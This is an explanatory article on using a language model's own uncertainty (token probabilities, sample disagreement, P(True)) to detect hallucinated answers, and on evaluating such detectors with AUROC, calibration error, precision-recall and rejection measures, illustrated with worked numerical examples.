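# Uncertainty-based hallucination detectors as evaluation metrics

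## Using a model's uncertainty to score its answers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its answers to factual questions read fluently whether true or false. A false or made-up answer presented as fact is called a *hallucination*. The obvious way to find hallucinations is to compare answers with a reference, such as a known correct answer or a source document, but for many questions no reference is available.

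An uncertainty-based detector is any procedure that uses a model's own uncertainty to score its answer, with a higher score meaning the answer is more likely a hallucination. Detectors compute the score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, from the disagreement between several of its answers to the same question, or from its activations, the internal values it computes while producing each word. These methods are reference-free because they don't need the correct answer during scoring. Researchers still need correct answers beforehand to test whether a detector works and, for some detectors, to train it.

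### How a model produces an answer

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is typically three or four characters long (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). The model uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*).

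The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_j P(t_j \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Programs usually store the logarithms of these probabilities (log-probabilities) and add them instead of multiplying. Here the sum is −0.223 + (−0.693) = −0.916, which is the logarithm of 0.4.

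Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, and the result is called the greedy answer. Detectors usually judge this answer because, as Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Too Consistent to Detect*, it reflects the model's best choice and other researchers can reproduce it. The greedy answer need not be the most probable answer overall, since a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations. A model can also produce an answer, called a sample, by drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. A second sample for the same question, drawn with a different random seed, may be different.

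A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the formula from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, the model gives each token $w$ a raw score $s(w)$, and the temperature $T$ divides every score before the scores become probabilities:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they give about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes that token, although Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that small variations between responses remain possible even then.

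Temperature affects detection by changing how uncertain a model looks. With the probabilities above, the chance that ten samples are all the most likely option is about 0.6% at temperature 1 and about 9% at temperature 0.5. Studies use different settings. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1, excluding the least likely tokens, while Tan and colleagues drew fifteen at temperature 0.5.

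### Three invented cases

In this invented example, three models each answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, sampling at temperature 1. The correct answer is Canberra. Answers that differ only in wording count as the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

| Case | Ten samples | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra 10 | Canberra (right) |
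| B | Sydney 10 | Sydney (wrong) |
| C | Canberra 6, Sydney 3, Melbourne 1 | Canberra (right) |

All thirty samples are flat statements, with no hedges such as "I think" or "I am not sure". The uncertainty in case C appears only in the statistics across its samples, so a user who saw just one answer would have no sign of it.

### Hallucination, confabulation and self-consistent error

Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. It once referred mostly to text that was unfaithful to a source document, such as a summary that added details. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of model errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Tan and colleagues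 avoid the word because it is ambiguous and write "error detection" instead.

Experiments usually use a cruder definition. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) counts any answer that differs from the dataset's correct answer as a hallucination, and most studies of uncertainty-based detectors do much the same. Refusals to answer need separate treatment. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares detectors, sorts responses into correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions, and excludes abstentions when testing detectors.

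Farquhar and colleagues object to grouping all kinds of wrong answers together. They single out confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, describes a simple test, which is to ask again with a new seed and see whether the answer changes. In the invented example, "Sydney" is a confabulation when it comes from the model in case C.

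The model in case B fails differently, answering Sydney every time it is asked again. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all of $k$ samples at a temperature above zero have the same meaning as the greedy answer. They set $k$ at 15 and call every other error inconsistent. This rule is strict, and the label depends partly on the number of samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95 on each independent draw, fifteen samples will all agree only about 46% of the time, while five samples will agree about 77% of the time. A single sample with a different meaning puts the error in the same class as errors that change on every draw.

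Here, "confabulation" has the same meaning as in Farquhar and colleagues. Kim and colleagues (October 2026) use it in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that recur under every phrasing of a question.

### The assumption that wrong answers are uncertain answers

All of these detectors rely on the assumption that wrong answers tend to be uncertain. Simhi and colleagues describe the intuition that a model often hallucinates when it lacks the knowledge to answer reliably, and that this lack also shows up as low certainty. *SAC3* (2023), a paper on checking the consistency of answers, gives a version for repeated samples. The samples should resemble each other if the model has the relevant knowledge, and diverge and contradict each other if it does not.

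This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim. A detector computes its score from the model and the question, while the truth of the answer depends on Australia. If the Australian government moved the capital to Sydney tomorrow, the probabilities and uncertainty scores for all three models would stay the same, but the ten answers in case A would become wrong and the ten in case B would become right. The definition of a token probability does not involve truth, so researchers can only establish a link between the two by taking many questions with known answers and checking whether the wrong answers came with more uncertainty. The result may differ between models and between sets of questions.

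A confabulation is uncertain by definition, since an answer that changes from one draw to the next has a probability below 1. It does not follow that most hallucinations are confabulations, or that an answer which changes is wrong. Training text contains errors and half-truths, and a model that has absorbed a common misconception can repeat it with high probability. A model could come to resemble case B this way, by learning the mistaken belief that Sydney, Australia's largest city, is its capital.

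Certainty and correctness are therefore separate properties, and an answer can have any combination of them:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is certain** | Case A. The score is low and the detector rightly leaves the answer alone. | Case B. The score is low and the detector misses the error. |
| **The model is uncertain** | Case C, when the answer is Canberra. The score is high and the detector raises a false alarm. | Case C, when the answer is Sydney or Melbourne. The score is high and the detector catches the error. |

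*SAC3* describes both kinds of failure. For some questions, a model gives the same wrong answer each time, so a consistency check accepts it. For a question about a senator, ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature zero but gave several incorrect answers at a higher temperature, so a consistency check would have rejected the correct answer.

Case C appears twice in the table, which shows a limit of any score that depends only on how the samples spread. Six Canberras, three Sydneys and one Melbourne produce the same score whether the user received Canberra or Sydney. The score can therefore indicate that the question is risky, but it cannot identify the right answer among the ten.

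The cutoff between "certain" and "uncertain" is also a choice. Simhi and colleagues set a threshold on a certainty score, and a stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, the usual metric for detectors, avoids this choice by measuring how often a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

### What a detector needs to see

Detectors differ in how much of the model they have to read. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

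With **black-box access**, a detector has only the model's text. It can compare several samples for the same question or ask the model to state its confidence in words. **Grey-box access** adds the token probabilities, so the detector can also use the likelihood of a single answer or weight each sample by its probability. **White-box access** adds the activations and other internal values. These are needed for a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether an answer is wrong. In case C, a black-box detector has the counts of six, three and one, a grey-box detector also has the probability of each answer, and a white-box detector can also use the network's internal values from when it produced the word "Canberra".

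The labels for levels of access to a model vary between papers. *Mycelium* (2026), a study that compares research on hallucination detection, uses only two levels and puts the model's own uncertainty signals under white-box access.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, has access to all three levels. Customers of a commercial service get what the company chooses to return, which has changed over time. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned the log-probability of each output token and up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, customers using that later model could request log-probabilities or set the temperature only with the model's reasoning switched off. A reply in J_Kvt's thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer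 forum, confirms that the 3.X generation of Gemini no longer returns log-probabilities.

Providers can restrict even black-box methods. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026, a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic had earlier blocked non-default temperatures on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A customer can still ask the same question ten times, but the company decides how random the answers are, which makes comparisons between different companies' models harder to interpret.

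### Scoring an answer and rating a model

A detector's basic task is to sort one model's answers, perhaps a few hundred of them, so that the wrong ones are near the top of the list. A user can then check those answers first, or the system can withhold them.

An evaluator might also average the scores over a set of questions and treat the average as a measure of how much the model hallucinates. This would rate models on questions for which nobody has written down the answers, but it requires scores to be comparable between models. One simple score is the share of samples that disagree with the greedy answer. The models in cases A and B both score 0, and the model in case C scores 0.4. On this question, the model that always answers Sydney ties for first place, and the model in case C comes last although its greedy answer is correct.

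One question proves little, and such accidents could average out over many questions. More questions would not, however, correct a shift in all of a model's scores. Sorting a model's answers depends only on the order of their scores, so if every score rose by 0.2, the detector would be just as good at finding the wrong answers, but the model's average would be 0.2 worse. Settings unrelated to the model's knowledge can shift the average. If the three cities in case C are single tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected share of samples that differ from the greedy answer falls from 0.40 to about 0.22 when the temperature is lowered from 1 to 0.5, while the greedy answer remains Canberra.

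## How AUROC grades a detector

To grade a detector, researchers first label each of the model's answers right or wrong. They then compute AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, from these labels and the detector's scores. Li and colleagues use AUROC as their primary metric, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most common choice. AUROC assumes that the labels are right, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelling errors can distort it.

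### From two rates to one number

Suppose a user flags every answer whose score reaches some threshold. Wrong answers count as "positives" because the detector is meant to find them. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct answers flagged.

For example, a detector might score three correct answers 0, 0 and 0.9, and three wrong answers 0, 0.9 and 1.5.

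| Flag scores of at least | Wrong answers flagged (TPR) | Correct answers flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold falls. It starts where the user flags nothing, passes through the three points in the table, and ends where the user flags everything. The area under this curve is 0.72.

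The same number comes from comparing every wrong answer with every correct one. A pair counts as 1 point if the wrong answer has the higher score, half a point if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise.

| | Correct, 0 | Correct, 0 | Correct, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, 0** | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| **Wrong, 0.9** | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| **Wrong, 1.5** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 6.5 points from 9 pairs, or 0.72. In general, for a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen correct one,

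$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{wrong}} = s_{\text{correct}})$$

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that, without ties, the area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. As the threshold falls past the score of a correct answer, the curve moves one step to the right. Its height at that step is the share of wrong answers already flagged, those that score higher than this correct answer. Adding up the areas under the steps gives the share of all pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher. When a wrong and a correct answer tie, the curve moves diagonally, so half of the pair's area lies under it.

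A perfect ordering has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means correct answers tend to get the higher scores. If every answer has the same label, there are no pairs of correct and hallucinated answers to compare, so AUROC is undefined. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), AUROC was undefined for Llama 3.3 70B on one set of questions because every labelled answer was a hallucination.

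### Scores that are often exactly zero

*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) explains the half point as breaking ties at random, and adds that people often leave it out because ties are usually rare. Ties are common, however, for detectors that compare repeated samples. The share of ten samples that disagree with the greedy answer can take only eleven values, and it is 0 whenever the model gives the same answer every time, as in cases A and B. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings, is also 0 when they all agree. Pawar and colleagues found that it was 0 for 39% of the hallucinated answers on a set of ambiguous questions and for 99% on a set of financial summaries.

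So many zero scores limit how high AUROC can be. No correct answer can score below zero, so a wrong answer that scores zero can at best tie with a correct one. If a share $z$ of the wrong answers score zero, AUROC cannot exceed $1 - z/2$. This limit is about 0.81 for the ambiguous questions and 0.505 for the financial summaries, where the measured values were between 0.49 and 0.50 for all four models.

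The treatment of ties can also change the AUROC of the same detector. Three of the nine pairs in the example above are ties. Giving them no credit lowers AUROC to 0.56, and giving them full credit raises it to 0.89. Software that processes tied answers one at a time can produce results from 0.56 to 0.89, depending on the order of the file. In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, Song and Lee (2026) found this flaw in the evaluation procedure of a benchmark for spotting unusual events in surveillance video. When they scored each clip by a model's final answer alone, the lowest and highest possible AUROC differed by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points when they used the probabilities behind the answer.

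Those probabilities also contained useful information. When Song and Lee used them only to break ties, they recovered at least 95% of the average advantage of the probability-based scores on every benchmark. Finer scores do not help by themselves. In one comparison, higher numerical precision raised the number of distinct scores from 137 to 65,885, but AUROC rose only from 85.26% to 85.27%.

### Why the scale and the error rate drop out

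AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compare an entropy with a probability without converting either. They also do not have to assume how fast the risk of error grows with uncertainty. Ielanskyi and colleagues say they use a rank measure because they do not assume that this relation is linear.

The share of wrong answers doesn't affect AUROC either, because each rate uses only one kind of answer. With ten copies of each correct answer in the example, the total is 65 points from 90 pairs, which is still 0.72. This helps when models differ in accuracy. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) covers five models that answer questions about medical images, with hallucination rates from 44.1% to 76.5%, and gives this as one reason for preferring AUROC.

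McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, distinguish comparing methods in general from deploying one. In a general comparison, nobody knows what threshold will be used or how harmful each kind of mistake will be, so there is no reason to weight some misranked pairs more than others, and AUROC weights them all equally.

A detector's AUROC on one set of questions may not carry over to another, because harder questions can change the scores that wrong answers get as well as the number of wrong answers. AUROC estimates are also imprecise on small test sets. On 30 items, Pawar and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.705 for one detector, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.90.

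### Calibration, thresholds and false alarms

A score is calibrated if a user can read it as a probability, so that about 30% of the answers with a score of 0.3 are wrong. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, measures this separately with the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into ten bins by predicted probability and takes the average gap between prediction and outcome:

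$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share wrong in bin } b - \text{mean score in bin } b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong. A detector that gives 0.98 to every wrong answer and 0.97 to every correct one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its calibration error is 0.92. If it gave 0.05 to every answer instead, it would have no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5. Many uncertainty scores are not probabilities. Entropy, for example, can exceed 1, so an evaluator would have to convert it to a probability using labelled answers before measuring its calibration.

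AUROC also doesn't show where to set the threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can suit different users. For example, detector X might rank half of the wrong answers above every correct answer and scatter the other half at random among the correct ones. Detector Y might rank every wrong answer above the lower half of the correct answers and mix them at random with the upper half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. A user who can tolerate an FPR of only 1% catches about half of the errors with X and 2% with Y. At an FPR of 50%, X catches three quarters of the errors and Y catches all of them.

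How much false alarms burden a user depends on the model's error rate, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 10%, and a user applies it to 1,000 answers.

| | 50 of 1,000 answers wrong | 500 of 1,000 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 30 | 300 |
| Correct answers flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 200 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 24% | 86% |

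With 50 errors, the user has to check 125 answers to find 30 of the errors, and about three flags in four are false alarms. Precision, the share in the last row, differs greatly between the two columns even though the TPR and FPR are identical. Farquhar and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe AUROC as capturing both precision and recall (another name for the TPR).

Precision falls further when errors are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a detector that caught all 20 at an FPR of 20% would also flag 196 correct answers, and only about 9% of its flags would be right.

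False alarms also accumulate when a detector scores every token instead of every answer, because each token can trigger one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) considers texts of about 120 tokens. Keeping false alarms to 1% of hallucination-free texts of that length requires a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.01% per token. At 1% per token, about 70% of those texts would trigger at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent.

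### Measures reported beside AUROC

Three other kinds of measure fill some of these gaps.

| Measure | Question it answers | Depends on the error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | If a reviewer works down from the highest score, how many of the flags are real errors? | Yes |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | How many errors does the detector catch within a set allowance of false alarms? | No |
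| Accuracy after rejection | How accurate is the model on the answers that remain once the most uncertain ones are gone? | Yes |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the TPR, and researchers often abbreviate the area under it to AUPRC. Average precision, one way to compute this area, weights the precision at each threshold by the share of errors newly caught there and adds up the results. In the six-answer example, the precision is 1, then 2/3, then 1/2, with one third of the errors caught at each step. The average precision is therefore 0.72, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence. With ten copies of each correct answer, average precision falls to 0.42, while the AUROC stays at 0.72.

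*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the area under the precision-recall curve beside AUROC because hallucinations may be the rarer class. This area should be compared with the share of wrong answers, which is roughly what random scores would give. In the endoscopy benchmark, one detector had an area of 73% on a model that hallucinated 76.5% of the time, so it scored slightly below that baseline. Its AUROC was 37%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

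McDermott and colleagues reject the widespread belief that the precision-recall area is generally better when one class is rare. For scores without ties, they show that

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{FPR}(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

where $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen wrong answer, $\pi$ is the share of wrong answers and $F(t)$ is the share of all answers that score above $t$. Near the top of the list $F(t)$ is small, so dividing by it makes false alarms there count for more. This suits a reviewer who has time for only the highest-scoring answers. It suits a user who must find nearly every error much less well, however rare the errors are. They also prove that the measure can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common, which matters if a test set mixes easy and hard topics.

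Ties also cause problems for the precision-recall curve. Some software draws straight lines between the curve's points, which can add area that no threshold achieves. In one of Song and Lee's tests, this gave an area of 74%, against an average precision of 51%, although no usable threshold had a precision above 52%.

Fixing the FPR is closer to how an organisation with a limited number of reviewers would use a detector. Pawar and colleagues report the TPR at FPRs from 1% to 15%, and the best method depends on the FPR. On the ambiguous questions, a score based on token probabilities did best at 1% to 3%, and a score that also uses disagreement between samples did best at higher FPRs. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) permits an FPR of 30%, at which its detector catches between 66% and 88% of hallucinations on three sets of questions. For the 1,000 answers with 50 errors, a TPR of 66% at that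 FPR would mean 33 errors caught and 285 false alarms. The paper warns that users should weigh the consequences of false alarms before adopting such a limit. If many answers score zero, the desired FPR may not be available. For example, if 90% of correct answers score zero, the user can only choose an FPR of up to 10% or flag every answer.

Rejection measures apply to a system that declines to answer when uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues define rejection accuracy at X% as the model's accuracy on the X% of questions where it is most confident, and summarise it over all cutoffs as the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). If the system withholds the 125 flagged answers in the worked example, 855 of the remaining 875 are correct, so accuracy rises from 95% to 97.7%, but users also lose 95 correct answers.

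AURAC depends heavily on the model's original accuracy. Rejecting answers at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so a useless detector on a model that is right 95% of the time has an AURAC of about 0.95, while a perfect detector on a model that is right 60% of the time reaches only 0.91. AURAC can therefore fairly compare only detectors tested on the same model and questions. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also reports the prediction rejection ratio, which corrects for this by comparing the detector with random rejection and with an oracle that rejects wrong answers first. At the cutoff above, random rejection would leave accuracy at 95% and the oracle would raise it to 100%, so the detector achieves a little over half of the possible gain.

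## Signals in token probabilities

The uncertainty scores that take the least computation come from the token probabilities of an answer. The model already computes these as it generates the answer, so the simplest detectors need only grey-box access, without training or a second model.

### Sequence probability, perplexity and entropy

Let $p_j$ be the probability of the $j$-th of an answer's $L$ tokens. The sequence log-probability is the sum $\sum_j \log p_j$, and detectors reverse its sign so that a higher score means more uncertainty. Perplexity also divides by the number of tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

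$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_j\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 1 means every token had probability 1, and a perplexity of 2 means the tokens were, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so both put outputs in the same order and have the same AUROC.

Both scores use only the tokens that appear in the answer. Entropy uses the whole distribution at a position, including the tokens that the model did not pick:

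$$h_j = -\sum_{w} P_j(w) \log P_j(w)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, extended entropy from single tokens to whole outputs. There are far too many possible outputs to add up, so they draw $S$ samples $a_s$ and average the negative log-probabilities, each divided by the length $L_s$ of its sample:

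$$\text{length-normalised entropy} \approx -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{L_s} \log P(a_s \mid \text{question})$$

They wrote this for ensembles of translation and speech-recognition models, but it also works for a single language model. They give a variant that averages the token entropies $h_j$ along each sample, which may need fewer samples for a stable estimate.

Suppose the model in case C answers with a single token, the name of a city, and gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. A second model gives the cities the same probabilities but answers in a four-token sentence, "The capital is Canberra", whose first three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9. In ten samples, each model names Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once.

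| Score | "Canberra" | "The capital is Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Perplexity | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Entropy at the city's name | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Length-normalised entropy, ten samples | 0.90 | 0.29 |

The first three scores depend on which answer the model gives. If the first model had answered "Sydney", the negative log-probability would have been 1.20 instead of 0.51, so this score can rank the wrong answer above the right one in case C. Entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the model gives. None of the scores helps in case B if the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98. The perplexity of that answer, for example, would be only 1.02.

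### What length does to the scores

Every token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number that is at most 1, so longer answers tend to be less probable. If every token has probability 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens has probability 0.36 and an answer of 100 tokens has probability 0.006. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes this as an exponential fall in probability, which makes the negative log-probability grow linearly with length. A detector that used the negative log-probability directly would flag long answers because of their length.

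Perplexity corrects this, since it is 1.05 for both the 20-token and the 100-token answer. However, *Semantic Uncertainty* points out that dividing by length assumes that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. This assumption is misleading in the table above, where the predictable words "The capital is" lower the average. Length-normalised entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.29, although the second model is no more certain about the city than the first. Without the division, entropy would have risen to 1.16.

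Normalising for length does not reliably improve detection either. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, compared entropy over samples with and without this normalisation, using four chat models on two sets of questions. The unnormalised entropy had the higher AUROC in seven of the eight comparisons. However, the study used word-overlap labels, which can inflate the AUROC of scores that grow with length, as Santilli and colleagues showed.

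### Different wordings and buried errors

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about text, much of which is unrelated to facts. Suppose the model in case A, which always names Canberra, starts its answer with "Canberra" 50% of the time, "The" 30% of the time and "It" 20% of the time. The entropy of its first token is 1.03, higher than the 0.90 in case C, where the uncertainty is about the city. A true answer with many natural wordings can therefore appear more uncertain than a guess with only one.

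Averaging causes the opposite problem. Imagine a 40-token biography in which 39 tokens have probability 0.99 and one, the year of birth, has probability 0.3. Its perplexity is 1.04. A biography of the same length with every token at 0.95 has a perplexity of 1.05, so it ranks as slightly more suspicious even though none of its tokens has a low probability. Taking the highest token entropy instead of the average would flag the year, but it would also flag places where the model was uncertain only about phrasing.

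*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty that arise when a model generates a biography. The first is about what to mention next, such as the person's field of study or graduation year. The second is about which word to use for the same thing, such as "art" or "painting". The third is about the fact itself, such as which field the person studied. Only the third bears on whether the text is true, but a raw token probability combines all three.

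### Relevance weighting and claim-level scores

Duan and colleagues respond by giving more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. To find the relevance $R_j$ of a token, their method deletes it and has a separate model measure how similar the text remains, on a scale $g$ from 0 to 1. The score, which they call TokenSAR (SAR stands for "shifting attention to relevance"), is a weighted average of the negative log-probabilities:

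$$R_j = 1 - g(\text{text}, \text{text without token } j), \qquad \text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_{j} \frac{R_j}{\sum_n R_n} \log p_j$$

In the answer "density of an object", for instance, "density" matters most. Duan and colleagues found that most tokens in one model's answers had little relevance but together accounted for most of the measured uncertainty. For "The capital is Canberra", weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80 would give a score of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for the plain average and 0.51 for the one-word answer, so weighting removes most of the dilution.

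Weighting tokens does nothing about alternative wordings, so the full method also compares samples. It raises the probability of each sample $a_i$ in proportion to the probabilities of the other samples that resemble it:

$$\text{SentSAR} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \log\Bigl(P(a_i) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k \neq i} g(a_i, a_k)\,P(a_k)\Bigr)$$

The constant $t$, which Duan and colleagues set to 0.001, controls how much the resemblance counts. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the samples. Averaged over the eight comparisons, AUROC was 0.675 for plain entropy over samples, 0.678 with token weighting alone, 0.727 with sample comparison alone and 0.724 with both. Token weighting improves more on length-normalised entropy, which averaged 0.644, so it seems to work mainly as a better way of normalising.

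Fadeeva and colleagues score individual claims instead of whole answers, because a long text can contain both true and false ones. A language model first splits the text into short claims and a program matches each claim to its words in the original. For every word, the method then looks at up to ten alternatives that the model considered. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text entails or contradicts another, sorts the alternatives into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that start a different kind of claim. The claim-conditioned probability (CCP) of a word leaves out the last group:

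$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning}}$$

The word itself counts among the alternatives that keep the meaning. For example, after "She studied" a model might give "painting" 0.30, "art" 0.20, "acting" 0.10 and "in" 0.40. If the inference model classifies "art" as equivalent to "painting", "acting" as a contradiction and "in" as the start of a claim about a place, the CCP of "painting" is (0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10), or 0.83, compared with its probability of only 0.30. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of the CCPs of its words, with function words such as "of" counting as 1.

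Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on model-written biographies of famous people in four languages. On 100 English claims that people had checked by hand, it reached an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.67 for the plain probability of the claim and 0.72 for FactScore, an automatic checker that can consult Wikipedia. A hundred claims from one model is weak evidence that CCP beats a fact-checker. Its advantage over plain probability is better supported, since it appeared for all the models they tested, although the scores for GPT-4 in Arabic were nearly equal, at 0.56 and 0.55. Every method did worse on claims later in the biographies, perhaps because models start with the easy facts. CCP adds only 3% to 8% to the running time once the claims are available.

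Neither method can detect uncertainty that the token probabilities do not reflect. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98, putting all the weight on that token yields an uncertainty score of 0.02, and CCP's score is no higher.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another way around the problem of wording is to have the model choose between two tokens. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled an answer from a model at temperature 1. They then gave the same model the question and the sampled answer, labelled as a "proposed answer", with the options (A) True and (B) False, and measured the probability it assigned to (A), which they called P(True). The number of ways to phrase the answer does not matter because the model evaluates one fixed phrasing.

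The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, used models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly without training as chat assistants. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall, and larger models were usually better at evaluating their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Twenty examples improved this, although examples helped calibration more than they helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them improved results more for short answers than for long ones.

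Kadavath and colleagues also noticed that it is harder for a model to judge its own answers than another model's. A model's samples are by construction answers that are plausible under that model, and samples from smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify.

Later results are much less encouraging. In Fadeeva and colleagues' automatically labelled English biographies, the AUROC of P(True) was between 0.53 and 0.61. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) obtained 0.51 to 0.61 for three models answering questions about tables, barely better than chance. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared P(True) with the average log-probability of the answer on multiple-choice science questions. P(True) had a lower expected calibration error for Phi-2 (0.06 versus 0.13) but a higher one for a small Qwen model (0.27 versus 0.12).

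Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may be part of the explanation. Kadavath and colleagues' models had no way to distinguish their own text from anyone else's. Chat formats mark who wrote what, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Changing only the supposed author in a P(True) prompt can therefore change the result.

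P(True) differs from the confidence a model states in its output. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses both. For stated confidence, the model sees the question and its answer and writes a number from 0 to 100, which a program divides by 100. For P(True), the program reads the log-probability of the option "True" and ignores what the model writes. The stated number is generated text, and a model that writes "95" after most answers produces many tied scores.

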